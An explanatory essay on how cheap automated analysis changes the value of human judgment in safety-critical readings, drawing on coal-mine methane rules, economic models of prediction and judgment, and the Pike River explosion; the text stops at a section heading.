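# Human Judgment in Safety-Critical Decisions as Automated Analysis Gets Cheaper

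## The named reader, the instrument and what "value" means

Many kinds of dangerous work may go ahead only after a qualified person has looked at a measurement and accepted it. A certified examiner tests the air for methane before each shift in an American coal mine. Engineers read pressure gauges in dams, inspectors check railway track for defects, and radiologists search mammograms for early cancers. Software can now do much of this analysis cheaply. Regulators, employers and the people who read these measurements therefore have to work out whether human judgment becomes worth more or less as analysis gets cheaper.

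Two people can agree on every fact about a mine or a clinic and still disagree about whether human judgment there is becoming more or less valuable, because "value" can mean the harm a person prevents, the pay that person commands, or the usefulness of having someone accountable for the result. The answer also depends on which part of the job the software has taken over.

### Five steps in one gas alarm

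A safety instrument is a device or test whose output people use to decide whether an activity is safe to start or continue. Examples include methane sensors, piezometers (which measure water pressure inside dams) and mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The person reading the instrument has to validate the measurement (check that it is sound), detect any abnormal value, interpret what caused it, decide what to do, and act.

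A methane alarm shows that software has advanced further in some of these five steps than in others. The alarm might come from a sensor in a return airway, the tunnel that carries used air away from the coal face, with the sensor connected to a monitoring system on the surface. The American rules for ventilating underground coal mines are in the eCFR, the federal government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.

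Validation is partly automatic. The system displays the status of every sensor and signals any electrical malfunction. But the eCFR's *§ 75.351 Atmospheric monitoring systems* also requires the mine to calibrate each methane sensor at least every 31 days, using gas of a known concentration, and to place it where its measurements represent the air in that part of the mine. A working sensor in the wrong place will give misleading readings without signaling a malfunction.

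The system detects methane without human help, giving an alert at 1.0% and an alarm at 1.5%. These are trigger levels, preset instrument readings at which somebody must take a specified action. Both are well below the concentration at which methane explodes, roughly 5% of the air.

People do the interpretation. A designated operator, on duty at the surface whenever anyone is underground, identifies the sensor and notifies the appropriate staff, who must promptly investigate the cause. The cause might be a blocked airway, a burst of gas from the seam, or a colleague calibrating the sensor. Whoever records it must add a name, a date and a signature.

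Federal regulation already settles much of the decision. Under the eCFR's *§ 75.323 Actions for excessive methane*, a mine that finds 1.0% methane in this airway must adjust its ventilation at once. At 1.5%, nearly everyone must leave the affected area, the power must be shut off, and other work must wait until the methane falls below 1.0%. People must still judge how to change the airflow and how far the affected area extends.

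People also take most of the action, disconnecting the power and walking out. The exception is the separate monitor that the eCFR requires on coal-cutting machines. It warns at 1.0% and automatically cuts the machine's power at 2.0% or whenever the monitor is not working properly.

Cheap automation has thus taken over detection, some of the validation and one emergency action. Gas detection is an easy case because a computer only has to compare a number with a threshold. A mammogram has no such number, so software has to learn from past images what an abnormality looks like, and it then does part of the interpreting as well as the detecting.

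### In the loop, on the loop, and answerable

A human is in the loop when a decision does not take effect until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by their causal role. The process cannot produce a decision without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise continue. By this test, someone whose sign-off is required is in the loop even if they sign routinely without looking at anything.

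Both arrangements exist in the same coal mine. Only certified examiners may go underground until one of them has completed the pre-shift examination, so the examiner is in the loop. The person who can shut down a cutting machine is on the loop. Between 1.0% and 2.0% methane, the rules require that person to stop the machine, but it will keep cutting if they don't. At 2.0%, the monitor cuts the power whether or not the person agrees.

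A named accountable person is an identified, qualified individual whom a law or standard makes answerable for a reading or for the decision based on it. The pre-shift examiner is one example, because the rules require the examiner's initials, the date and the time at each working place. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold that an organisation has to designate the overseer explicitly, train them, and give the role a place in its structure.

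A person can be answerable for a decision without being in the loop. The mine foreman must countersign the examiner's record, but has until the end of the foreman's next regular shift to do it. The miners do not have to wait for that signature and may have been underground for hours by then.

Industries also differ on whether safety should depend on such a person. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), software in medical imaging commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas many other safety-critical fields generally expect developers to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention.

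### Harm prevented, price and responsibility

The most obvious value of human judgment is the harm it prevents. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is demanding because human overseers miss errors and also introduce new ones by overturning correct outputs. A reader who approves every output prevents no harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes.

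Price is the wage or fee that a qualified reader commands. It follows supply and demand, and the law can create demand directly. Since miners cannot start a shift without a pre-shift examination, a mine has to pay a certified examiner whether or not the examiner ever finds gas. If certificates are scarce, the price will be high even where the harm prevented is small. A reader who regularly averts disasters, however, may earn little if many others could do the same work. Economic models of attention and scarcity are attempts to predict how cheap analysis changes this price.

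The usefulness of human judgment in assigning responsibility is harder to measure. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found that the law typically does not state why a human is in a decision process or what that human is supposed to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors and bearing accountability, and point out that some may conflict.

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, explains more clearly what it means to bear accountability. It distinguishes between the duties that come with a post, causing an outcome, legal liability, and moral responsibility, which it grounds in answerability. A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask them to justify it. Whether that person is also to blame depends on how good their reasons are. On this account, an AI system can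 cause harm but cannot be morally answerable for it, so making analysis cheaper does not provide anyone to question after an accident.

The danger is that the person supplies nothing else. Ryan and colleagues describe the operator as a potential "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for outputs they did not create and perhaps could not have understood. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, liability law may encourage the developer of a self-driving car to hand control to the driver in a split-second emergency, because the driver is then more likely to bear the cost of the crash. That is also when the driver is least able to use the control. Such an arrangement has value for the manufacturer but none for the pedestrian. A duty to answer can still protect people if it makes the examiner look harder, but the benefit is then the extra gas the examiner finds, which belongs under harm prevented.

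### Cheaper analysis and better analysis

Cheaper analysis means more readings for the same money, as when a mine replaces one sensor with ten of the same quality. Better analysis means fewer errors in each reading, as when the mine replaces that sensor with a single, more reliable one. New systems often bring some of both, which makes it easy to overlook that the two change the value of a human check in opposite directions.

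The National Academies explain that machine learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Errors can also multiply when a system is used somewhere new, such as when a hospital serving military veterans or a rural population adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Even if a system reduces the total number of misses, those that remain may be of kinds nobody has seen before.

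### The net value of a human check

For the harm prevented, simple arithmetic shows how the quantities interact:

**net value = (machine misses × catch rate × loss per miss) − (false overrides × cost of each) − cost of review**

The catch rate is the share of the machine's misses that the human reader finds. A false override occurs when the reader overturns a correct machine output. A similar version of the formula appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. In that version, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. The formula there assigns the same loss to every error. In a mine, the losses from an undetected build-up of gas and a needless stoppage differ enormously,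 so it makes sense to count them separately.

The numbers in this example are invented. A site takes 10,000 readings a year, and a person reviews each one for £20. The machine misses a hazard once in 1,000 readings, the person catches half of those misses, and each uncaught miss costs £1m. The person also overturns 1% of correct outputs, and each needless stop costs £10,000.

| Per year (invented figures) | Starting case | Machine ten times more accurate | Ten times as many readings |
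|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Machine misses | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Loss the person prevents | £5m | £0.5m | £50m |
| Cost of false overrides | about £1m | about £1m | about £10m |
| Cost of review | £0.2m | £0.2m | £2m |
| **Net value of the person** | **about +£3.8m** | **about −£0.7m** | **about +£38m** |

With the better machine, the same reader doing the same work costs more than they save. The reader breaks even when the machine makes about one miss in 4,200 readings. Even a reader who caught every miss would leave the arrangement £0.2m short, because of the hundred needless stops. A reader who overturned fewer than 0.3% of correct outputs would be worth having again.

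The loss per miss matters just as much. If the one remaining miss is rare and catastrophic and costs more than £2.4m, the check pays for itself even with the better machine. The example also omits the worst kind of false override, where the reader silences a correct alarm, which can cost as much as a miss.

The person also doesn't have to review everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* models a policy of showing people only the machine's low-confidence outputs. If the better machine flags 500 of its 10,000 readings as doubtful, and a miss has an 80% chance of being among them, reviewing only those 500 yields about +£0.34m, compared with −£0.7m for reviewing all of them. The gain depends on the machine assigning low confidence to the readings where it misses something, which is doubtful for hazards unlike anything in its training data.

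The £38m in the last column is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. It assumes that each extra reading covers a new place or a new danger. If ten sensors all miss the same pocket of gas, they miss only one potential explosion, so ten times the readings would not prevent ten times the harm. The figure also assumes that there are enough attentive reviewers. If a review takes half an hour, 10,000 reviews need about three full-time people and 100,000 need about thirty, all as alert as the original three. The 50% catch rate is also an assumption, and real rates have to come from experiments on whether people notice a machine's errors.

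A site would also need to know its machine's miss rate, and a low rate takes a long time to establish. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it takes about 3,000 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000. By the same calculation, showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, or three years of readings at the invented site. The real wait would be longer, because readings taken minutes apart from the same sensor are not independent. Until then, the site cannot be sure which column of the table applies to it.

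## What economic models predict when analysis gets cheaper

The net-value formula gives the value of finding what a machine missed. Economists have mostly studied the next step, deciding what to do with a correct answer. Several expect this work to become more valuable as analysis gets cheaper.

The economist Joshua Gans, writing with Agrawal and Goldfarb, made an early version of the argument in the article *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016). They described machine learning as a cheap source of predictions. A prediction, in their sense, is any missing information that someone works out from information they already have, whether or not it concerns the future. Identifying a disease from X-rays and blood tests is an example. Judgment is weighing the options once the prediction is made, as when a doctor and a patient choose between two treatments.

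When something becomes cheaper, people want more of its complements (things used with it) and less of its substitutes (things it can replace). Cheap computer arithmetic raised demand for the parts of digital cameras and reduced demand for film chemicals. The three economists argued that cheap prediction would likewise lower the value of human prediction, a substitute, and raise the value of human judgment, a complement. If diagnosis costs little, doctors will diagnose more people, find more early disease and face more decisions about treatment.

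More predictions require more human judgment only if each one leaves something to decide. In a coal mine, a preset methane level often determines when to evacuate, so extra alarms can lead to more evacuations without much more judgment.

### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

Two years later, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) narrowed their claim in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. In their small model, better prediction makes one kind of judgment more valuable and another kind less valuable.

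A person must choose between a safe action and a risky one, such as stopping work in a mine and continuing it. Stopping is worth S. Continuing is worth R in good conditions and r in bad ones, with R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and continuing is worth less than stopping on average (½(R + r) < S), so a person with no further information will stop.

A machine then reveals the true conditions with probability e and otherwise reveals nothing. When it reveals them, they are good half of the time, and work can continue for a payoff of R instead of S. Without any human judgment, the machine therefore raises the expected payoff from S to S + ½e(R − S).

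Judgment concerns facts that the machine does not measure. With probability ρ/2, a hidden opportunity adds Δ to R, and with the same probability, a hidden cost instead subtracts Δ. In a mine, the opportunity might be an urgent pump repair that would prevent flooding, and the cost might be a roof fall that has blocked the escape route while the machine correctly reports clean air. Both are large enough to change a decision. A known opportunity makes it worth continuing even when nobody knows the conditions, so ½(R + Δ + r) > S. A known cost makes it worth stopping even when conditions are good, so R − Δ < S.

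Judgment is worth something only when it changes what the person does. Suppose the machine has revealed nothing, so that the person was going to stop. Finding a hidden cost gives them one more reason to stop and changes nothing. Finding a hidden opportunity leads them to continue, and they gain the difference between ½(R + Δ + r) and S. For a person who finds every opportunity, this gives:

**value of judgment about hidden opportunities = (1 − e) × (ρ/4) × (R + Δ + r − 2S)**

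Now suppose the machine has reported good conditions, so that the person was going to continue. A hidden opportunity no longer affects the decision, but a hidden cost does, because the person who finds it stops and receives S instead of R − Δ. For a person who finds every hidden cost:

**value of judgment about hidden costs = e × (ρ/4) × (S − R + Δ)**

If the machine reports bad conditions, the person stops, regardless of what else they know. The paper's Proposition 1 is that better prediction (a higher e) substitutes for judgment about hidden opportunities, making it less valuable, and complements judgment about hidden costs, making it more valuable. When people have little information, they hold back, and only good news can change their decision. Better information leads them to go ahead more often, so someone has to notice the reasons not to.

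Many people are presumably about as good at one kind of judgment as at the other. Adding the two values shows that their combined skill becomes more valuable as e rises only if S − r > 2(R − S), meaning that the loss from continuing in bad conditions is more than twice the gain from continuing in good ones. This condition does not depend on Δ, the size of the hidden facts.

Two sets of invented payoffs give opposite results.

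| Per decision (invented figures) | Severe downside | Mild downside |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping (S) | 0 | 10 |
| Continuing in good conditions (R) | 10 | 19 |
| Continuing in bad conditions (r) | −100 | 0 |
| Size of hidden opportunity or cost (Δ) | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that there is one (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Value of perfect judgment, no prediction (e = 0)** | **0.25** | **0.225** |
| **Value of perfect judgment, e = 0.5** | **1.25** | **0.125** |
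| **Value of perfect judgment, perfect prediction (e = 1)** | **2.25** | **0.025** |

Human judgment becomes nine times as valuable when the downside is severe and loses almost nine-tenths of its value when it is mild. A methane explosion costs far more than a shift's coal is worth, so gas readings seem to belong in the severe category. However, these figures overstate the value of human judgment, because the person in this model never makes a false override and works for free.

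In the model, *e* measures how often the machine gives an answer, and the answer is always right, so raising *e* is closer to making analysis cheaper than to making it better. The economists also consider a machine whose good news is true only with probability *a*, and they assume that the person cannot tell when it is false. The value of judgment about hidden costs is then *a* times what it was before, so it rises as the machine becomes more accurate. In the net-value formula, greater accuracy lowered the value of human judgment because it left the person with fewer misses to find. Both effects can occur in the same mine, where a more accurate gas sensor makes it less useful to question the sensor's readings but more useful to ask whether the escape route is open.

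Agrawal and colleagues consider a machine that can give more answers only by making them less reliable. They conclude that, under some payoffs, an organisation whose staff are good at spotting hidden downsides does best to accept less reliable answers in order to get more of them. This is awkward for a safety regulator, because the staff's competence then becomes a reason to install a less reliable machine.

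### When the default is to keep running

All of this assumes that people stop unless they have a reason to continue. A pre-shift examination works that way, but a coal-cutting machine keeps running at moderate methane levels unless somebody intervenes.

The default also depends on how likely people think bad conditions are. The model uses a chance of one half, which is far too high for most hazards. With the severe payoffs in the table, anyone who put the chance below about 9% would expect to gain by carrying on.

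The 2018 paper omits this case, but its method extends to it easily. Suppose ½(R + r) > S, so that work continues when the machine reveals nothing. Finding a hidden opportunity then doesn't change the decision, because the person would have continued anyway. Finding a hidden cost always stops the work, because R − Δ and r are both less than S.

Without a prediction, the person who finds a hidden cost avoids an even chance of R − Δ or r, and the ability to find such costs is worth (ρ/4)(2S − R + Δ − r). With perfect prediction, the machine has already stopped the work in bad conditions. The person's discovery now matters only in good conditions, and the ability is worth (ρ/4)(S − R + Δ). Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the effect of prediction on the value of this judgment:

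**−ρ(S − r)/4**

This is always negative, so prediction becomes a substitute even for judgment about hidden costs. This happens because someone who stopped work over a blocked escape route would sometimes, by luck, also have got people out of bad air, and the machine now does that. With S = 0, R = 10, r = −8, Δ = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the value of perfect judgment falls from 0.45 without prediction to 0.25 with perfect prediction.

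The fall in the value of judgment can be slight. If bad conditions have probability *p* instead of one half, the effect is −ρp(S − r)/2, which is small when the machine rarely detects bad conditions. With the severe payoffs and a 5% chance of bad conditions, work continues by default, and the value of perfect judgment about hidden costs falls from about 4.5 to about 4.3. Both values are much higher than those in either column of the table.

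Suppose a law changes the default so that nobody may work without a clear reading, while the payoffs remain those under which the value of judgment fell from 0.45 to 0.25. Without prediction, nobody works, so judgment about hidden costs is worth nothing. With perfect prediction, it is worth 0.25. The rule therefore makes human judgment more valuable as prediction improves, rather than less. A pre-shift examiner, who is in the loop and needs clean air before approving a shift, stands to gain from better instruments, while the operator of a cutting machine, who is on the loop, is more likely to lose.

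### Who decides when attention is short

An engineer or a radiologist makes many decisions in a day, and attention given to one is not available for the others. Agrawal and colleagues include this limit in their model by letting Δ vary between situations. The more situations a person monitors, the fewer hidden costs they find in each.

They use Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what happens. If a manager approves whatever a subordinate recommends, the subordinate has real authority even though the manager has formal authority. Similarly, real authority passes to the machine when its prediction settles a decision that no person looks at.

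According to Proposition 3, the person's best policy is to monitor only situations where Δ is above a cut-off and leave the rest to the machine. Human input would still improve decisions at the cut-off, but the person withholds it because monitoring those situations would make them less attentive where more is at stake.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer can watch up to three sites where the machine's predictions are perfect, with S = 0, R = 10 and ρ = 0.1. A hidden cost would be 100 at the mine, 50 at the quarry and 20 at the depot. Finding every hidden cost would add 2.25 at the mine, 1.00 at the quarry and 0.25 at the depot. But the engineer finds only 90% of them when watching one site, 80% when watching two and 70% when watching all three. Watching only the mine is therefore worth 2.03, watching the mine and the quarry 2.60, and watching all three 2.45. The engineer should ignore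 the depot, because watching it as well would gain about 0.18 there but lose about 0.33 at the other two sites.

If high-stakes situations become more common, the person should concentrate on a narrower range of them and leave more to the machine (Proposition 5). Better prediction can have the same effect, depending on how quickly the person's performance falls as they take on more.

This is a reasonable way to ration attention if people know in advance where the stakes are high. The engineer in the example knows that a hidden cost at the depot can't exceed 20. People in charge of real hazards often have to guess how high the stakes are, and a site with no known problems may have one that nobody has found yet. The engineer also keeps formal authority over the depot. If the law names them as the person accountable for all three sites, they will have to answer for decisions they sensibly chose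 not to examine.

### O-ring automation

Automation can also free people's attention. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a chain of essential tasks, any of which can ruin the result if done badly. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several such tasks. Output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

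The five steps of a gas alarm have this structure, since a correct detection is useless if someone misinterprets it. Suppose an examiner has three hours for three tasks that must all go right. The chance of getting a task wrong is inversely proportional to the time spent on it, so it is 10% after one hour and 5% after two. If the examiner spends an hour on each task, all three go right 72.9% of the time.

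A machine now takes over one task and gets it wrong 15% of the time, which is more often than the examiner did. If the examiner spends the saved hour on the other two tasks, giving each an hour and a half, the overall success rate still rises, to 74.0%. If the employer instead cuts the examiner's time to two hours, the examiner makes as many errors in those tasks as before, and the success rate drops to 68.9%. A machine that is less accurate than the examiner can therefore make the site safer or more dangerous, depending on how the employer uses the hour it saves.

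Because success rates multiply across tasks, automation also makes the remaining human work more valuable. If machines do two of the three tasks and succeed at each 90% of the time, an extra percentage point of success in the human task adds 0.81 points to the overall success rate. If they succeed 99% of the time, it adds 0.98. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that pay can rise under partial automation. They also find that employers may automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve gradually, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. The share of a job's tasks that software can do is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to the job.

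Higher value does not guarantee higher pay for any particular reader. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* draws on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problems and exceptions require more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise even as employment falls. If software does the hardest part, more people can do the rest and wages may fall. By this reasoning, if software interprets a mine's gas readings and the examiner is left to walk the route and sign the book, examiners' pay should fall unless the law keeps their certificates scarce.

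### The cost of checking and the supply of people who can check

The examiner in the O-ring example spends the spare time on their own tasks and never checks the machine's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make checking the main constraint. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what it takes for a machine to do the work:

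**cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)**

Knowledge here includes both public information and a firm's private data. Doubling computing power and knowledge together cuts this cost to a quarter. The cost to verify is what it takes for a person to establish that the machine did the work properly:

**cost to verify = price of an expert's time × delay before the truth emerges ÷ the expert's experience**

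The delay is the time it takes for an error to become apparent. It can be milliseconds for a mistake in computer code and years for a venture capital investment. Someone with a handheld detector can confirm a methane reading in minutes, but a judgment that a slope is stable may take decades to prove right. Experts can often anticipate a result without waiting for it, but they charge more. If someone with twice the experience charges three times as much per hour, verification takes half the time but costs 50% more.

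Cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task but does little to lower the cost of verifying the result, unless someone builds tools that help experts see problems sooner. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing set of tasks that a machine can do for less than a person's wage but that nobody can afford to check. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and argue that firms will use machines there anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. A legal duty to sign off the results would not necessarily help, because signing costs almost nothing even when verifying them is expensive.

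They present this as a departure from the work of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. A person who can recognise good work in a single output may still be unable to keep up with a hundred systems at once. On this account, verification time is the scarce resource, and human judgment becomes more valuable because it is in short supply.

There may also be fewer people able to supply it. Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that grows through education and practice and decays as knowledge goes out of date:

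**yearly change in expertise = δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × existing expertise**

Here δ is a constant that sets the pace of learning, γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, σ is the quality of the simulation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work), and *d* is the share of expertise that decays each year. Because education and practice are multiplied together, no amount of education can make up for a complete lack of practice. Juniors get their practice from routine work, which firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop".

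Some invented numbers illustrate how large and how slow the effect could be. Suppose γ is 0.3, for a mostly practical skill. If automation removes 90% of juniors' routine work and nothing replaces it, the flow of new expertise falls by about 80%, and the stock eventually falls by the same proportion. Verification would then take five times as long. But if expertise decays at 5% a year, half of the decline in the stock would take 14 years. A mine or hospital could rely on the people it had already trained for a decade and notice few problems. Replacing all the lost work with simulations half as good as the real thing would limit the eventual loss to about a third.

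This differs from deskilling, in which trained people lose an ability, because here the next generation never acquires it. Rules that protect the senior post may not help. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that keeping a job's tasks bundled together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job in which people used to do the automated work. A law that requires a named accountable person might therefore protect today's engineer but eliminate the post in which a successor would have trained.

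The evidence so far is limited. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and expert work, concluded that experiments support a shift of human work towards verification and oversight, but that the shift barely shows in labour-market data yet. Neither finding is specific to people who read safety instruments. If expertise decays as slowly as in the example, the problem would appear in employment figures long before it appeared in accident figures.

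### If machines learn the judgment too

All these predictions depend on a limit to what machines can do. Readers questioned that limit as soon as Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb published their article in 2016. One asked why a machine that could predict the human consensus on an ethical question could not adopt it. Another pointed to the article's example of driverless cars, whose designers trained them to predict what a human driver would do. A machine that predicts the driver's decision, and not only the state of the road, replaces the driver. Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb had already conceded in the article that some judgment would turn into prediction.

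In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues accepted that this could happen. Each time a person stops work because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example to learn from. They suggested three limits on this learning. Privacy may keep the necessary data out of reach, workers may sabotage the training of their replacements, and some events are too rare to learn from.

Rarity is the most safety-relevant of these reasons to rely on people, but it is weaker than it looks. A system that pools records from a hundred mines will have data on many more near-explosions than any one examiner has seen. People have an advantage in rare events only if they can reason through a situation that is new to both them and the machine. The economists define judgment to include drawing analogies for unfamiliar situations, but they assume that people do this accurately, while acknowledging that real human judgment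 is biased.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb gave a fuller answer seven years later in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). They argue that full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance, whereas a person can adapt it to the case at hand. They call this difference the flexibility gap. In their model, a worker keeps improving a piece of work until they fail to spot another improvement, so small differences in judgment compound. A person who spots the next improvement 80% of the time makes four improvements on average. An automated system that is 90% as good spots it 72% of the time and makes about 2.6, or 64% as many. To compete, the system would have to gain over 50% more from each improvement, through better execution or lower costs. Better tools also benefit the person using them, so full automation can become less attractive as tools improve.

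This answer is weak because the economists assume the gap without explaining what keeps it open. Catalini and colleagues object that the gap is shrinking. Systems that keep learning after deployment and can simulate the consequences of an action need not follow judgments fixed in advance. Experts also help close the gap, because every correction they make while checking a machine can become training data for its successor. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

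The O-ring model has a similar problem, since human work gains value in it only while machines cannot do some essential task well. Gans acknowledges in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. The worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever, but the employer's option to automate fully is also more valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by accumulating data. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, investment flows disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and the economy approaches full automation in the long run. The bottleneck that makes human work valuable in the O-ring model therefore attracts the investment that removes it. This may take a very long time for a hazard that generates one useful example a decade.

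Catalini and colleagues expect the need for verification to last, because somebody has to establish whether the machine did what people wanted. But checking may become cheap too. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what would happen if organisations could afford to have machines evaluate everything. (Jev is a commercial AI model for fast, structured decisions.) A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might check them all. However, many checks do not amount to many independent opinions. Hill cites a study of nine leading AI models used as judges, which found that together they supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Catalini and colleagues also worry about using AI to verify AI, since systems with similar training tend to share blind spots. This is a strong reason not to count nine agreeing machines as nine checks, but a weaker reason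 to add a human check, which would also have to catch errors that the machines miss.

Hill distinguishes evaluation from authorisation, which is deciding that the grounds are good enough to commit an organisation to act. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to move towards those willing to accept liability for what machines do. A mine could therefore have software that found hidden downsides as reliably as its best engineer and still pay someone well to sign off on the results, whether or not the signature made anyone safer.

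## Pike River: gas readings that no one acted on

Economic models of judgment assume that whoever receives a machine's output can act on it. The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand had gas sensors, automatic power cut-outs and alarm software, yet for weeks no one acted on dangerous readings. On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the mine and killed 29 men. Two others in the access tunnel survived.

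In *What Happened at Pike River*, the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy judged that so much gas had most likely collected in the goaf, the void left where miners had cut out the coal. A roof fall there could have pushed the methane into the roadways. The commission could not establish what ignited it.

Methane explodes only when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air. Below that range there is too little fuel, and above it too little oxygen. A richer mixture is still dangerous because ventilation dilutes it as it moves through the mine, and it may reach the explosive range beside a motor or a hot engine.

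Fresh air reaches the coal face through the intake roadways, so a sensor in an intake can read close to zero while gas builds up at the face. A sensor in the return, which carries the used air away, measures gas from the workings only after it has been diluted. Gregory Borichevsky, the mine's technical services co-ordinator, estimated that methane at the face would be at least two to three times the level in the main ventilation shaft. By that estimate, 2% at the shaft would mean at least 4% to 6% at the face.

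### The instruments

The Royal Commission's *Gas monitoring* chapter lists eight fixed sensors connected to the surface control room, five in the intake and three in the return. Only one of the return sensors still worked on the day of the explosion. The "hydro panel" in the table is the area where miners had been cutting coal with a high-pressure water jet since September.

| Instrument | Reported to the control room? | Condition on 19 November 2010 |
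|---|---|---|
| Five sensors in the intake | Yes | Working, but too imprecise for their purpose |
| Sensor in the hydro-panel return | Yes | Out of action since 13 October |
| Sensor near the water jet | No, only to the jet's operator | Working, but left no permanent record |
| Sensor at the bottom of the ventilation shaft | Yes | Out of action since 4 September |
| Sensor at the top of the ventilation shaft | Yes, but outside the main alarm software | Working, but could not show more than 2.96% |
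| Sensors on mining machines | No | Mostly well maintained, but workers sometimes bypassed them |
| Hand-held detectors | No, deputies wrote readings in shift reports | Often in short supply, and could not read above 5% |

Some of the mine's electrical equipment could have ignited methane, according to the Royal Commission's *Electrical safety* chapter, so the mine relied on the intake sensors to cut the power if gas leaked in. The sensors had to show that methane was no higher than 0.25%, but their margin of error was also 0.25 percentage points, so a reading of 0.25% could mean anything from no methane to twice the permitted level.

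The sensor at the top of the shaft was therefore the control room's only source of readings from the return. It hung on a two-metre rope, and an inspection on 4 November found it wet and muddy. Because of an installation mistake, the system on the surface would have shown 5% methane, the most the sensor could measure, as 2.96%. A calibration the same day missed the fault because it used gas containing 2.5% methane, which the system could display. An instrument in that state also gives people a reason to dismiss its high readings, an argument that comes up again in the case of the Brumadinho dam.

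Methane above 5% could also make the sensor stick, which showed as a flat line on the controllers' screens. This happened twice between 6 and 8 October, after a fan failure had let the mine fill with gas. Douglas White, the general manager and acting mine manager, signed a ventilation survey dated 7 October that noted, in red capitals, that the monitor had stuck at 2.8%. He later told the commission that he had not known of any flat lines and would have investigated them. Before the sensor at the bottom of the shaft stopped working, its readings had differed plainly from those at the top, and nobody had investigated that either.

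The mine installed a monitoring program called Safegas in 2008, which requires the operator to acknowledge every alarm and records the response. On 8 October a manager proposed using it for all gas monitoring, and White agreed. Six weeks later the sensor at the top of the shaft was still not connected to it.

### The last weeks

These instruments were poor, but they gave plenty of warning. New Zealand law required miners to withdraw when methane reached 2% of the general body of air. According to the Royal Commission's *Ventilation* chapter, the deputies, the officials who inspected the workings on each shift, reported 2% or more on 48 occasions in the 48 days from 3 October to 19 November. They reported 5% on 21 occasions, and the true level may have been higher because their detectors could not read above 5%.

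The monitoring system recorded 12 methane spikes above 1.25% between 25 October and the explosion. A calibration explained one and a fan restart another. Four of the remaining ten were above 2.5%. Borichevsky wrote afterwards that methane at the shaft had routinely exceeded 1%, occasionally exceeded 2%, and passed 3% more than once in the final weeks. The display stopped at 2.96%, which is inconsistent with the account of readings above 3%.

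The display fault hid how high the worst methane spikes went, but the sensor could still show both levels at which the law required the mine to act. The mine had to cut the electricity when methane exceeded 1.25% and withdraw people at 2%. If the diluted air in the shaft was at 2%, some of the air further in almost certainly contained more methane.

High readings did sometimes lead to action. On 20 September Masaoki Nishioka, a consultant on hydro mining, noted repeated high methane in the hydro panel. The mine halted cutting and traced the problem to a leaking stopping, a barrier that directs the airflow. The leak was so bad that air was recirculating and methane had accumulated in the explosive range. On 1 October the company agreed to stop the water jet until a new main fan was running.

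On 30 October, a roof fall in the goaf knocked over a stopping, and a deputy measured more than 5% methane in the return. The mine's managers treated the event mainly as property damage. Stephen Ellis, the production manager, closed the incident form on 19 November, the day of the explosion. The form referred to an "extensive investigation", but the commission found no evidence of one. Ellis said he would not have closed the form without reading a report.

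### The missing ventilation engineer

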